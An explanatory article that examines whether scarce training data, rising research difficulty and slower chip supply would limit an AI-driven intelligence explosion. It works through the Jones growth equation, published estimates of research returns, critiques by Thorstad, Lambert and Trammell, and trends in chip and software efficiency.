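# Limits on an AI-driven intelligence explosion from data, diminishing returns and chip supply

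## How AI could speed up its own development, and three things that could slow it

An intelligence explosion is a hypothetical period in which AI progress keeps speeding up because AI systems do the work of improving AI. The idea dates from the 1960s, when no machine could do that work, but AI companies now hand much of it to their models. *When AI builds itself*, published by Anthropic, reports that by May 2026 the company's model Claude wrote more than 80% of the code entering Anthropic's codebase, while people still chose most of the goals. Researchers disagree about what would happen if AI took over the rest. Those who doubt a runaway process often point to three limits: training data better than anything humans have made is scarce, each further improvement takes more research than the last, and the stock of AI chips grows more slowly than the supply of AI labour.

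### Good's argument and the step it leaves out

The mathematician Irving John Good, who had worked with Alan Turing on early computers, gave the idea its name. In a 1962 essay, *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence*, he imagined people teaching a machine its own construction and asking it to design a larger and more economical one. He expected an "explosive" development in science to follow, far faster than any before it. Good generalized the argument in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), where he defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever. Because designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design even better machines, and there would "unquestionably" be an intelligence explosion that left human intelligence far behind. He added that the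 machine would be the last invention people need make only if it were docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control, a condition that later quotations often drop.

Good's premises imply that improvement can continue, but not that it gets faster. Suppose a machine needs 12 months to design a successor that is better by some fixed amount, the successor needs 9 months for an equal improvement, and the one after that needs a little under 7. Each step takes three quarters as long as the one before, so the total never exceeds 48 months, however many steps there are. Now suppose the difficulty of improvements grows faster than the machines' ability, so that the steps take 12, 16 and then about 21 months. Progress slows down, even though every machine still designs a better one, as Good said.

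In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013), Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the risks of advanced AI, used the term "returns on cognitive reinvestment" for how much more able AI becomes at improving AI when it works on improving itself. He compared this to the average number of new neutrons that each neutron produces in a nuclear reaction. Below 1, the reaction dies away. In the first reactor, built in Chicago in 1942, the number was 1.0006, and the neutron count doubled every two minutes; in a bomb it might be 2.3. Yudkowsky described three corresponding futures for AI: a "fizzle", in which equal gains require ever more computing power; a "combustion", in which AI adds to growth much as earlier technologies did; and an explosion. As evidence for an explosion, he pointed to human evolution, where the later large gains in brainpower did not take ten times as long as the earlier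 ones. He called this version of the argument heavily oversimplified, and evidence about brains shaped by natural selection may not apply well to software written by researchers.

Economists have since restated the question in terms of a measurable quantity, the doubling time, which is how long something takes to double. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, note that better algorithms cut the training needed to match GPT-2, a language model from 2019, by a factor of 700 in seven years. Training efficiency therefore doubled about nine and a half times, or about once every nine months. A constant doubling time means exponential growth at a steady percentage rate, whereas an intelligence explosion requires doubling times that keep shrinking.

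An elasticity is the percentage change in one thing that follows from a 1% change in another. If a shop raises its price by 1% and sells 2% less, the elasticity of sales with respect to price is minus 2. For AI, the relevant elasticity is the percentage change in the amount of improvement researchers add each month when the software is 1% better. Cunningham and colleagues show that doubling times shrink if this elasticity is above 1, stay constant if it is exactly 1, and lengthen if it is below 1. They call this shrinking self-sustaining acceleration if it happens without growth in human labour or chips from outside the loop. They reserve "intelligence explosion" for mathematical models in which capability reaches infinity in finite time, like the series of steps that fits inside 48 months. The term usually means only that progress keeps speeding up.

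### The inputs, and one turn of the loop

Five inputs go into a new AI model:

- Research labour is the work of finding, coding and judging improvements. When AI systems do it, it is AI labour, counted as the number of human researchers it would replace.
- Experiment compute is the computing power that tests research ideas, often on models much smaller than the final one.
- Training compute is the computing power for the training run that produces a model.
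- Inference compute is the computing power that runs finished models, including those that do research.
- Data is the material a model learns from: text, images, expert demonstrations and practice tasks.

Practice tasks have become important because of reinforcement learning. In this method, a model attempts a task many times, a program or another model scores each attempt, and training makes the high-scoring behaviour more likely. Companies build virtual environments for this training, and Transformer's *A data bottleneck could slow the superintelligence race* compares them to videogames for AI models. The method works best where checking an answer is easier than finding it, as in mathematics and coding.

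Researchers can turn these inputs into a better model in two ways. They can use more computing power and data with the same methods, which is roughly how OpenAI got from GPT-2 to GPT-3, or they can improve the software. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) uses "software" for nearly everything except the hardware: the structure of the model, the training method, the preparation of data, and the tools around the finished system. Software is more efficient when it needs less computing power to reach a given capability. Effective compute is physical computing power multiplied by software efficiency, so a company can double it by using twice as many chips or by finding methods that need half as many for the same result.

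A company with a fixed stock of chips and a newly trained model could use some of the chips to run 10,000 copies of the model as researchers. The copies would propose changes to the training method, write the code and test the changes on small models, which would use more of the chips. If their work doubled software efficiency, the next training run on the same chips would produce a model that would previously have taken twice the training compute. If the improvement also halved the compute needed to run a model of given ability, the company could start the next round of research with 20,000 copies instead of 10,000, each more able than before.

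This sequence doesn't specify how long each cycle takes. A training run can last months, however many researchers are waiting for it. People are also still part of the loop. Anthropic finds that Claude matches or outperforms skilled humans at carrying out a well-specified experiment, but falls well short of them in choosing which problems to pursue.

### Better software, better chips, more chips

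The company in this example never acquired a new chip. If progress kept speeding up without new chips, the result would be a software intelligence explosion. AI could also raise effective compute through hardware, and Forethought's *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?* (2025) distinguishes two further loops. In the chip technology loop, AI designs chips that do more computation for the same energy. In the chip production loop, AI and robots build more chips.

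The loops respond at very different speeds. A software improvement can take effect within days to months, as soon as the company has tested it or, at the latest, when it trains its next model. A better chip design has to go through engineering, test production and volume manufacture, which commonly takes a year or more even when a suitable factory exists. New factories take several years to build and equip, and they depend on specialised machines whose makers would also have to expand. AI might shorten all these delays, but it would first have to change how people build factories and machines. The difference in speed explains why so much of the debate concerns software alone. Forethought's *Bottlenecks to an Intelligence Explosion in a Data Centre* (2026), a podcast episode, adds that an explosion without new chips or factories would be harder to govern.

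Revenue connects the loops, because more capable AI earns more of it and companies spend it on chips and data. Cunningham and colleagues point out that this is clearly already happening inside AI companies, but they expect the wider economic loops to run more slowly than the software loop.

### The combined argument

The case that data, difficulty and chips would hold back an intelligence explosion runs as follows.

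1. Companies have improved their training data by drawing on human experts and on things that experts have built. Once AI surpasses the best of that material, it must construct better data from scratch, which costs more.
2. Researchers tend to find the easier improvements first, so each further doubling of software efficiency takes more research than the last.
3. AI research needs chips as well as labour, and the stock of chips grows more slowly than the supply of AI labour. Each AI researcher therefore has less and less computing power to work with.
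4. AI cannot expand the supply of good data or of chips fast enough to make up the shortage.

So once AI does AI research, progress will speed up less than it would if it depended only on the amount of AI labour, and it may not keep speeding up.

The least disputed of these premises is that research gets harder as a field advances. In industries from farming to semiconductors, steady progress has required more and more research. But rising difficulty alone would not necessarily prevent an intelligence explosion, because AI labour might grow faster than the difficulty does.

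The premise about data depends on what Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won’t prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026) calls the human-quality ceiling, which is the quality of the best training data obtainable from human experts and the things they have built. A skilled undergraduate's worked solutions lie below this ceiling, and a future superintelligence's would lie above it. The essay accepts that progress becomes harder above the ceiling but argues that this slows every stage by about the same proportion. If each step in the earlier example took 50% longer, the first three would last 18, 13.5 and about 10 months. The total would rise from 48 months to 72, but progress would still speed up. The argument depends on the slowdown staying about constant. If the work needed to make better data grew by a third at every step, it would completely cancel the speed-up in the example.

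Chip supply is a different difficulty, which Whitfill and Wu describe in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025). Research needs both thinking and computing power, so a shortage of computing power could hold back progress however much thinking is available. The size of the effect depends on whether extra thinking can replace experiments, for instance by identifying the few worth running. It also depends on the fourth premise, which critics of the argument attack most directly. If AI could quickly get more computing power out of existing factories, or build new ones, the shortage would ease.

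### Four conclusions that are easy to confuse

People who say there will be no intelligence explosion may mean any of four things, and evidence for one is often weak evidence for another.

They may mean that AI research will not be fully automated. A lack of data could be one cause, since Forethought observes that there is plenty of data that shows how to code but not much that shows good research judgement. Regulation or slow adoption could also keep people in jobs that AI could do. But partial automation could still speed up research a lot. If people spend their time choosing directions and AI does everything else, each person can direct far more research than before.

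A bolder claim is that progress will not speed up at all. This could hold even with full automation, if all the added AI labour went into offsetting the growing difficulty of the work. Ramez Naam, a technology writer, gives this as one of his reasons for doubting that an explosion is near in *Where’s the “intelligence explosion”?* (2026), where he says better AI may be necessary just to maintain the pace. The claim already looks doubtful as a description of the present. Salvaggio (2026) reports in *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement* that the evaluation group METR estimated that Anthropic's models recently gained in one year what would earlier have taken two.

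The three limits mostly support a more moderate conclusion, that progress speeds up but by less than Good supposed. The speedup could still be very large. Software efficiency that doubles every six months grows fourfold in a year. If AI labour cut the doubling time to two months and held it there, efficiency would grow 64-fold in a year, with progress three times as fast but not accelerating. *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* (Trammell, 2026) describes one way this could happen. Two teams that discover the same algorithm add one algorithm to the world's stock, so more AI researchers help only to the extent that they can divide up the work. If their ability to divide it improves too slowly, automation raises the growth rate once, without further acceleration. Naam also expects extremely rapid progress, but estimates that the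 self-improvement loop would have to be five to ten times stronger to sustain itself.

Finally, progress may speed up for a time and then level off. Cunningham and colleagues call this temporary acceleration a growth spurt and give two causes. AI may improve some parts of the training process but not others, until the unimproved parts account for nearly all the cost. Or a part may approach the limit of how much it can improve. For example, a program that already uses half of a chip's capacity can at best double its speed.

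Any intelligence explosion must level off eventually because physics limits what computers can do, but how far away those limits are is much less certain. Forethought estimates that software could improve by about twelve factors of ten. The group starts with the computation a human brain performs in a lifetime of learning, which is about 100,000 times less than it projected for training GPT-6. It then adds four to ten factors of ten, arguing that people learn from poor material and that evolution had to work within biological constraints. The estimate assumes that one computation in GPT-6 is worth about as much as one in a brain, which nobody has established. The group also estimates that about six factors of ten remain in chip technology, only two of them within reach of present designs, and about five in chip production on Earth. Even if software had only six factors of ten left, half the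 estimate, effective compute could still grow a millionfold before software reached its limit.

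## Why each further improvement takes more research

In 1995 the economist Charles Jones put the rising difficulty of research into an equation for economic growth, and researchers now apply it to AI. The equation shows how fast research can get harder before progress stops speeding up.

### The Jones equation

For software, the equation is:

dA/dt = δ · R^λ · A^(1−β)

A is the level of software efficiency, and the left-hand side, dA/dt, is how much A rises per month or year. R is research effort, which for now can mean the number of researchers. The constant δ (delta) sets the overall speed of research but does not affect whether progress speeds up or slows down.

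The exponent λ (lambda) describes how much extra researchers help when they work at the same time. If λ is 1, twice as many researchers make twice as much progress each month. The gain is usually smaller, because some researchers duplicate each other's work. If λ is 0.5, twice as many researchers make only 41% more progress, and doubling the pace takes four times as many researchers.

The exponent β (beta) describes rising difficulty. Its role is easier to see after dividing both sides by A, which turns the left-hand side into a percentage growth rate:

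growth rate of A = δ · R^λ · A^(−β)

If β is 0, the same group of researchers can improve software by the same percentage every year. If β is 1, each doubling of A halves the percentage growth that the group achieves.

When AI does the research, R is no longer independent of A. Software that is twice as efficient lets the same chips run twice as many AI researchers, so R = cA, where c depends on the number of chips. Putting this into the equation gives:

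growth rate of A = δ · c^λ · A^(λ−β)

The growth rate rises with A if λ is larger than β. Economists usually write this condition as r > 1, where r = λ/β is the returns to research. If r is below 1, growth slows as software improves, and if r is 1, growth stays exponential. The elasticity described earlier, which has to exceed 1 for progress to speed up, is 1−β when the number of researchers is fixed and 1−β+λ when their number grows in proportion to A.

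Each doubling of software efficiency takes time proportional to A^(β−λ), so it takes 2^(β−λ) times as long as the one before. Suppose λ is 1 and the first doubling takes 12 months. If β is 0.5, so that r is 2, the next three take about 8.5, 6 and 4.2 months. If β is 1.5, so that r is about 0.67, they take about 17, 24 and 34 months. Research gets harder in both cases, but software becomes 16 times as efficient in about 31 months in the first and about 87 months in the second.

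Duplicated work makes these changes more gradual. If λ is 0.5 and β is 0.25, r is still 2, but the doublings take 12, 10.1, 8.5 and 7.1 months. So r determines whether progress speeds up, but how sharply it does so depends on the sizes of λ and β.

Another way to read r is as the number of times software efficiency doubles when cumulative research effort doubles. This reading lets researchers estimate r before AI takes over the research. If efficiency and effort have both grown at steady rates for a long time, r is roughly the growth rate of efficiency divided by the growth rate of effort.

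### Falling research productivity outside AI

Much of the evidence that research gets harder comes from technologies other than AI. Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020), in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, compared research effort with progress across a range of industries, products and firms. They treated growth as the effective number of researchers multiplied by research productivity, the growth that each researcher yields. Wherever they looked, effort was rising substantially while productivity was falling sharply.

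For the US economy as a whole, the effective number of researchers is total investment in intellectual property divided by the average earnings of highly educated men, rather than a headcount. Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho (2024) report in *Estimating Idea Production* that this number grew by 5.15% a year from 1948 to 2014. Over the same years total factor productivity, the output that an economy gets from a given amount of labour and capital, grew by 1.41% a year. Dividing productivity growth by researcher growth gives an r of 0.27, close to the 0.32 that Bloom and his colleagues estimated. At 0.32, with λ equal to 1, each doubling would take more than four times as long as the last.

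Their best-known result is that it now takes more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s to keep up Moore's law, the doubling of the number of transistors on a chip about every two years. The Register's *Boffins fear we might be running out of ideas* (2017) reports, from an earlier version of the study, that research productivity in semiconductors fell by about 6.8% a year.

The chip result implies a high r, although sceptics of an intelligence explosion often cite it. From 1971 to 2014 the density of chips doubled about 21 times while research effort doubled just over four times, which gives an r of about 5. Equitable Growth's *Must-Read*, a commentary on the study, noted that chips were by then some 32 million times as dense as in the early 1970s, so it was hardly surprising that the next doubling took many more researchers than the first. Productivity per researcher can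 therefore fall for decades in a field whose returns are well above the threshold. Growth in chip density did not take off on its own because companies had to hire new researchers rather than getting a proportional number of them from denser chips.

The result for the whole economy is also less secure than it looks, because research effort and productivity both rose so smoothly after 1948 that almost any explanation fits. Erdil and colleagues calculate that, for estimating λ and β separately, 67 years of data carry about as much information as three independent observations. They could not rule out, at the usual level of statistical confidence, that λ was zero, which would mean the measured research had no effect on growth. Few people believe that, but other evidence is needed to show that research drives growth and to estimate r precisely.

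### Estimates of r for software

Erdil and his colleagues then estimated r for five kinds of software. Their best data come from Stockfish, a free chess program whose developers test each proposed change by having versions of the program play one another. The researchers converted gains in playing strength into the increase in computing speed that would have had the same effect, and measured research effort by the number of tests per day.

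For the other four fields, they had only an average rate of progress over several years, and counted the authors who published on the subject. They began with a wide range of possible values for r, from about 0.03 to 37, and narrowed it with that single observation.

| Field | Period | Measure of research effort | Central estimate of r | 90% range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computer chess | 2013–2024 | Tests per day | 0.83 | about 0.6–1.1 |
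| Computer vision | 2012–2022 | Published authors | 1.4 | 0.8–2.4 |
| Reinforcement learning | 2015–2019 | Published authors | 1.6 | 0.5–3.7 |
| Logic-puzzle (SAT) solvers | 1997–2018 | Published authors | 3.5 | 1.3–6.9 |
| Linear programming | 1998–2018 | Published authors | 1.1 | 0.2–3.1 |

Only the range for SAT solvers, programs that look for a way to satisfy a long list of logical conditions, lies entirely above 1. That estimate relies on a rough figure for progress, which the researchers inferred from a statement that better algorithms had mattered at least as much as better hardware. Epoch AI's summary of the work, *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?*, gives most weight to chess, where r falls just short of the threshold. It also points out that the vision figure measures the cost of training a system and the reinforcement learning figure measures how much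 practice a system needs, whereas the simple loop depends on the cost of running AI researchers.

Chess also shows how much the estimate of r depends on the method. Each year, Stockfish became 55% more efficient while testing grew by 23%, so dividing the growth rates would give an r of 2.4. The fuller statistical model, which follows the timing of individual gains and allows for sudden jumps such as the program's switch to a neural network in 2020, gives about a third of that. Dividing the growth rates works only when efficiency and research effort have both grown steadily for long enough, which may not be the case in AI.

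In Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson's best guess for r was a higher range, between 1 and 4. They started from the estimate of 1.4 for computer vision, which they considered more relevant to advanced AI than the other four. As a rougher check, they looked at algorithms of all kinds. The typical family improved by 28% a year on large problems, while the number of US programmers and computer science graduates grew by about 7% a year, which suggests an r of about 4. They then adjusted upward for two kinds of progress that training efficiency leaves out. Techniques applied after the main training run multiply the gains from better training, which they thought might as much as double r. New capabilities, as opposed to old ones achieved with less compute, might plausibly double it again.

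All of this progress took place while researchers' computing power was growing, so Eth and Davidson lowered their range for r to between 0.5 and 2 for a company with a fixed stock of chips. The adjustments are informed guesses, and each is large enough to move r from one side of 1 to the other.

Measuring research effort by headcount can also bias estimates of r in either direction. It is often unclear whom to count. For a chess program, it might be the program's own developers or everyone who works on game-playing software. Counting a narrow group in a new field makes r look low, because the group starts small and grows quickly. If newcomers are less productive than existing researchers, a headcount overstates the growth in effort, which also makes r look too low. Estimates of r are too high when they credit researchers with progress that came from growth in computing power. Ho and Whitfill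 (2025), in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, calculate that allowing for experiment compute could cut r about threefold, to below 1.

Cunningham and colleagues try to avoid the problem by including computing power in research effort, weighting the growth of each input by its share of spending. On their figures, software efficiency and research effort both roughly triple each year, so r is about 1. But AI companies do not publish what they spend on each input, and their staff numbers include many people who do no research. Estimates of software progress also vary widely. The highest that Cunningham and colleagues list is tenfold a year, which would make r about 2.1 if research effort still tripled.

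None of these estimates establishes whether r is above or below 1 for AI research, but they make it unlikely that returns to software research are as low as in the economy as a whole, where r is about 0.3.

### Thorstad's argument that difficulty will win

*Against the singularity hypothesis* (Thorstad, 2024) makes a philosophical case against an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems would improve themselves at an accelerating rate until they were orders of magnitude more intelligent than people. It compares the growing difficulty of research to fishing in a deep pond without putting any fish back. The first fish are near the surface and easy to fool, while the later ones are warier and live deeper down. A billion dollars of drug research, adjusted for inflation, led to more than forty drugs approved by US regulators in the 1950s, but fewer than one by the 2000s. Rich countries raised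 spending on agricultural research by more than 60% between 1971 and 1991, yet growth in crop yields slowed.

Thorstad accepts that AI researchers might have one advantage over human ones. Research gets harder partly because people must master more existing knowledge before they can add to it, and AI systems are good at that. But he argues that the main cause is "a feature of problems, not agents". Any sensible researcher makes the easy discoveries early, so the remaining ones are harder for everybody. Even a small decline in research productivity would become very large over many rounds of self-improvement.

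Thorstad also puts the burden of proof on those who predict an explosion. The philosopher David Chalmers had argued that greater intelligence always brings a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. His evidence was that Alan Turing, who was only modestly more able than an average person, invented the computer, while an average person invents nothing important. Thorstad replies that this single observation comes from the very beginning of computing, when the easy discoveries were still available, so it cannot show that returns will stay high as AI improves by many orders of magnitude. He cites population growth as a warning. A 1960 model fitted to a long period of accelerating growth predicted an infinite population by 2026.

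Another objection concerns what counts as an improvement. The number of transistors in the best chips rose about 33 million times between 1972 and 2022, but hardly anyone would say that computers became 33 million times more intelligent. Thorstad cites evidence that exponential growth in computing power has brought only linear gains in chess ratings, weather forecasting and predicting how proteins fold. This matters for the Jones equation because the condition r > 1 holds only if A is measured so that doubling it doubles research effort. If software becomes twice as efficient by some technical measure but adds only 50% to the research that AI can do, the loop is weaker than r indicates.

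The performance figures are less damaging to the case for an intelligence explosion than they seem. Chess ratings are logarithmic, with each extra 100 points multiplying a player's odds by the same factor, so a steady rise in rating represents exponential improvement. If a model of the same ability costs half as much to run, a company can run twice as many copies on the same budget. It is unclear how much research the extra copies, or more able ones, would add.

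### Why rising difficulty does not by itself stop acceleration

Thorstad's examples show that β is above zero, but progress slows down only if β is larger than λ, which is a much stronger claim. He says himself that declining research productivity concerns what a fixed amount of research achieves, not how much research AI will supply. The amount of research would grow, because each improvement in software would allow more of it.

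His point about compounding therefore applies to both sides, because compounding makes either outcome more extreme without favouring one over the other. If λ is 1 and β is 0.5, then after 20 doublings of software efficiency, an equal percentage improvement takes about 1,000 times as much research as at the start. But the same chips can now run about a million times as many AI researchers, so progress is about 1,000 times as fast. If β were 1.5 instead, difficulty would have risen about a billionfold, and progress would be about a thousandth as fast as at the start.

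Bloom and colleagues attribute exponential growth, such as that in chips, to large increases in research effort that made up for falling research productivity. Chip companies increased their effort by hiring more people, so it could grow only as fast as budgets and the supply of engineers allowed. In a software intelligence explosion, the extra effort would come from the AI systems that the research improves.

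Thorstad's doubt about whether high returns would last is harder to answer. The calculation above assumes that β stays at 0.5 through 20 doublings, and nobody has evidence for that. If β instead starts at 0.5 and rises by 0.1 with each doubling, the doublings take 12, 8.5, 6.4, 5.2, 4.5, 4.2 and 4.2 months, and later ones take longer. Progress speeds up for about three and a half years, and by the time it slows, software is more than 100 times as efficient.

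Progress can be fast even if r is below 1. Forethought works through a case in which r is 0.7 and the first doubling after full automation takes a month. The next four doublings take 41, 55, 74 and 100 days. Software improves about 30-fold in a little under a year, even though progress slows throughout. The starting speed can matter more to people living through the change than whether progress is accelerating.

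### Friction and duplicated work

The reply to Thorstad assumes that extra AI researchers do useful work. In *Lossy self-improvement* (2026), Nathan Lambert, an AI researcher who writes about how companies train language models, doubts that the extra researchers will do enough of it. He agrees that AI is becoming central to AI research and expects a year or more of rapid progress. But he argues that a runaway loop would need models to keep improving themselves, each generation to bring larger gains than the last, and the process not to lose efficiency. He expects friction to undermine all three conditions.

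Progress slows partly because AI can automate only a narrow range of research. An agent can run experiments to reduce a model's prediction errors on a test, because the test gives a clear score. But fewer errors do not always make the model more useful to people, and the best researchers have to improve many things at once and get separate ideas to work together. Lambert estimates that more than 90% of the difficulty in the later stages of training comes from gaining the last 1–3% of performance, especially without making the model worse at other tasks. He also borrows the term "complexity brake" from Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen, who argued that each advance in understanding intelligence makes the next one harder. Allen's evidence included a decline in patents per person since the 19th century, which is a weak guide to AI because patent counts also depend on law and business practice.

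According to Rosa Del Mar's (2026) summary of the essay, Lambert also expects steeply diminishing returns from running more agents in parallel, because they tend to try similar solutions and still have to wait for human supervision.

These frictions affect different parts of the equation. The complexity brake is a high β, and agents that repeat each other's work mean a low λ. The need for human supervision stops useful research effort from growing in proportion to A. That limit would disappear if AI took over the supervision, whereas the others could remain after full automation. Lambert describes real difficulties but does not quantify them, and r could still be above 1. His forecast that progress will look more linear than exponential also depends on the scale used to measure it. Cunningham and colleagues report that the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), a score that combines many benchmarks,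 rises by roughly equal steps each time training compute is multiplied by the same factor. Effective compute can therefore grow exponentially while the index rises in a straight line.

As evidence about the size of λ, Erdil and his colleagues cite a review of earlier studies that found fairly strong diminishing returns to adding research effort at any one time. They estimate λ at 0.39 for Stockfish, so doubling the number of tests speeds up progress by about 31%. Difficulty also rises slowly for Stockfish, with β at 0.48. If the program's improvements had fed back into its own development, each doubling would have taken only about 6% longer than the last.

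A constant λ may still be too optimistic. If λ is 0.5, multiplying the number of researchers by a million makes progress 1,000 times as fast, however many there were to begin with. Trammell finds this implausible. He imagines a robot factory that hires an enormous number of engineers to double its productivity. However many it hires, they can't do it in ten minutes, because they have to identify changes, make them and test them, probably several times over. He argues that at any moment there is a limit to how much research can usefully be done in parallel, and that raising it requires better tools for dividing up work and combining the results.

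Automation could raise the ceiling sharply at first. New copies of an AI system start with everything the original knows, and they can share code and results without years of training. But they also share the same biases. Trammell suggests that a hundred Einsteins might have taken longer to advance quantum mechanics than one Einstein working with one Niels Bohr. AI researchers are currently much less varied than human ones, though developers may be able to make them more varied.

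After that first jump, the outcome depends on how fast the ceiling keeps rising. If it rises at least as fast as the supply of AI researchers, r > 1 is still enough for an explosion. If it rises more slowly than that but faster than the technology improves, an explosion still happens, but later. An r below 1 also rules out an explosion on fixed inputs in Trammell's model, so the ceiling can only weaken the case for acceleration. Hardly anyone has tried to measure the ceiling. Trammell proposes giving larger and larger groups of AI agents the same task, such as training a small language model more efficiently, and recording how much progress each group makes in a fixed time. The results would show how large a group can get before extra agents mostly repeat others' work, and whether better coordination changes that size.

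## Why AI labour grows faster than the supply of chips

In the Jones equation, the number of AI researchers is proportional to software efficiency, and a single constant stands for the chips that run them. But AI researchers also need chips for their experiments. As software improves, the number of AI researchers grows faster than the stock of chips they share, however quickly companies buy more.

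### Counting AI labour

An AI worker is one running copy of a model that does research. AI labour depends on how many copies a company runs and how good they are:

AI labour = chips running AI workers × AI workers per chip × quality of each worker

Quality means the number of human researchers one AI worker would replace. A large model may need many chips, but those chips run many copies at once, so the formula uses the average number of workers per chip.

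Suppose a company has 10,000 chips running AI workers. Each chip runs 10 workers, and each worker does the work of one human researcher, so the company has the equivalent of 100,000 researchers. Over the next year, it increases the number of these chips 2.5-fold, and better software lets each chip run three times as many equally able workers. It now has 25,000 chips running 750,000 workers, so AI labour has grown 7.5-fold. The company has gone from one chip for every 10 workers to one for every 30. If the same happens the next year, it will have one for every 90.

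Buying more chips does not change this ratio. If the company had bought none, it would have 300,000 workers and one chip for every 30. If it had increased its chips tenfold, to 100,000, it would have 3 million workers and still one chip for every 30. AI labour therefore outgrows the chip stock whenever software improves, as long as the company uses the same share of its chips to run AI workers. If the share used for experiments also stays the same, experiment compute grows 2.5-fold, like the chip stock, while AI labour grows 7.5-fold. Whether that slows research depends on how well extra thinking can replace experiments.

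Computing power per human researcher has been rising. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) cites an estimate that OpenAI's staff grew about 2.3-fold a year, while Epoch AI estimates that the company's computing power grew around fourfold a year in 2024 and 2025. On those figures, computing power per employee rose by about 70% a year. The software progress of recent years came during this rise, which a large supply of AI labour would reverse.

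Quality is the hardest part of the formula to measure. If each worker in the example also became 50% more productive, AI labour would grow more than 11-fold. But extra workers cannot always make up for lower ability. Tadepalli points out that a simple count implies that enough first-year computer science students could outdo Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models, at AI research. He therefore separates efficiency, the output AI gets from a chip on tasks it can already do, from capability, the share of research tasks it can do at all. Within a single task, he assumes that many less able workers can replace a few better ones. When AI becomes able to do a new task, the same chips are spread over more kinds of work, so capability alone adds no AI labour.

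The hours that AI systems run are also a poor measure of AI labour. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that by mid-August the company's research organisation used 3.1 eight-hour days of agent time for every day of human work, up from less than one before June. These agents did not replace 3.1 researchers for each one employed. Over the previous six months, people had to step in at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a human four to eight hours.

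### How fast the supply of chips is growing

In October 2026, Epoch AI estimated in *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* that the computing power of AI chips sold each quarter had grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. Growth had been roughly sixfold in 2023, when companies rushed to buy Nvidia's H100 chip after the release of ChatGPT and GPT-4. Epoch AI sees some signs of further slowing, but they are not statistically significant and may reflect a lull between chip generations. Nvidia had recorded no sales of its new Rubin chips by the quarter that ended in July.

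Jason Li's *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*, published by Epoch AI in November 2026, gives a much higher estimate. It finds that the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year. The October estimate covers chips sold in each quarter, whereas Li counts all chips sold to date. The two estimates also measure different properties of a chip.

Sales and the total stock can grow at different rates for a while. Suppose companies sell 100 units of computing power in the first year and sales then grow 2.5-fold a year, to 250, 625 and 1,563. The total stock rises from 100 units to 350, 975 and 2,538, so its annual growth slows from 3.5-fold to 2.8-fold and then 2.6-fold, approaching that of sales. Similarly, Epoch AI estimates that the world's stock of AI computing power tripled in 2025, while new installations were 2.7 times those of 2024. By the time of Li's estimate, the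 stock of raw computing power was growing 2.6-fold a year, almost the same as sales. The difference between stock and sales therefore explains very little of the gap between 2.5 and 4.6.

Most of the gap comes from how the estimates measure a chip. Epoch AI measures raw computing power by the number of 8-bit arithmetic operations a chip can perform per second at its peak, and converts this to H100s. Google's TPUv7, for example, counts as about 2.3 H100s. But a chip that runs an agent often spends much of its time waiting for data. For each new piece of text, it has to read from memory both the model and a stored record of the session so far, which gets long when an agent works for hours. In *Changing how we measure AI chip inference performance* (2026), Li therefore compares chips on memory and communication between chips as well as arithmetic. Epoch AI estimates that the total memory bandwidth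 of AI chips, the rate at which they can read data from memory, has grown by a factor of 4 to 4.5 each year.

Li's index compares hardware, so better software adds to the 4.6-fold growth. If a company's chips improved in line with the world's stock and better software let it run three times as many AI workers on the same hardware, its AI labour would grow almost 14-fold in a year. Its raw computing power would grow only 2.6-fold, so raw computing power per AI worker would fall to less than a fifth of its starting level instead of a third. The fall might be smaller, because experiments with reinforcement learning use much of their computing power to run models and would benefit from the better memory too. Epoch AI also expects the 4.6-fold pace to slow.

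A single AI company can increase its computing power faster than the world's supply of AI chips grows by taking a larger share of that supply. Anthropic's spending on compute is growing about fourfold a year and OpenAI's about threefold, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. Chip performance per dollar is also improving by 49% a year, according to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*. The leading AI companies can still increase their share because they do not use most of the world's AI chips, but eventually their growth will depend on how many new chips the factories make.

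### How fast software efficiency is growing

The threefold gain in the example is close to several published estimates of software progress. The compute needed to train a model to predict text as well as GPT-2 has fallen 700-fold since 2019, or about 2.5-fold a year. Cunningham and colleagues list five other estimates of training efficiency, and Tadepalli uses an estimate for the cost of running finished models.

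| What the estimate covers | Gain per year | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| Training to GPT-2's level, 2019–2026 | 2.5-fold | 9 months |
| Pretraining, small models | 1.5-fold | 21 months |
| Pretraining, largest models | 2.5-fold | 9 months |
| Pretraining, overall | 3-fold | 8 months |
| All stages of development, lower estimate | 3.5-fold | 7 months |
| All stages of development, higher estimate | 10-fold | 4 months |
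| Running a model at a fixed score on science questions | 3.2-fold | 7 months |

The rates in the table range from 1.5-fold to tenfold, and Tadepalli finds that sources disagree by an order of magnitude. Even modest differences become large over time. Efficiency rises 17-fold in seven years at a rate of 1.5-fold a year, but about 600-fold at 2.5-fold a year.

Researchers disagree partly because they count different things. Some estimates cover only pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. They leave out everything companies do afterwards, including reinforcement learning. That omission is one reason Eth and Davidson adjusted their estimate of r upward.

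The answer also depends on the size of the model, because some methods save a larger fraction of the compute in large training runs than in small ones. The table therefore has separate rates for small models and the largest ones. A rate from small experiments may understate what a leading company gains.

Missing data adds to the problem. Cunningham and colleagues note that estimates of the training compute of models released since 2024 are uncertain, and they ask companies to publish the real figures. The estimates of 3.5-fold and tenfold are both supposed to cover all stages of development, so the gap between them suggests how poorly outsiders can measure this.

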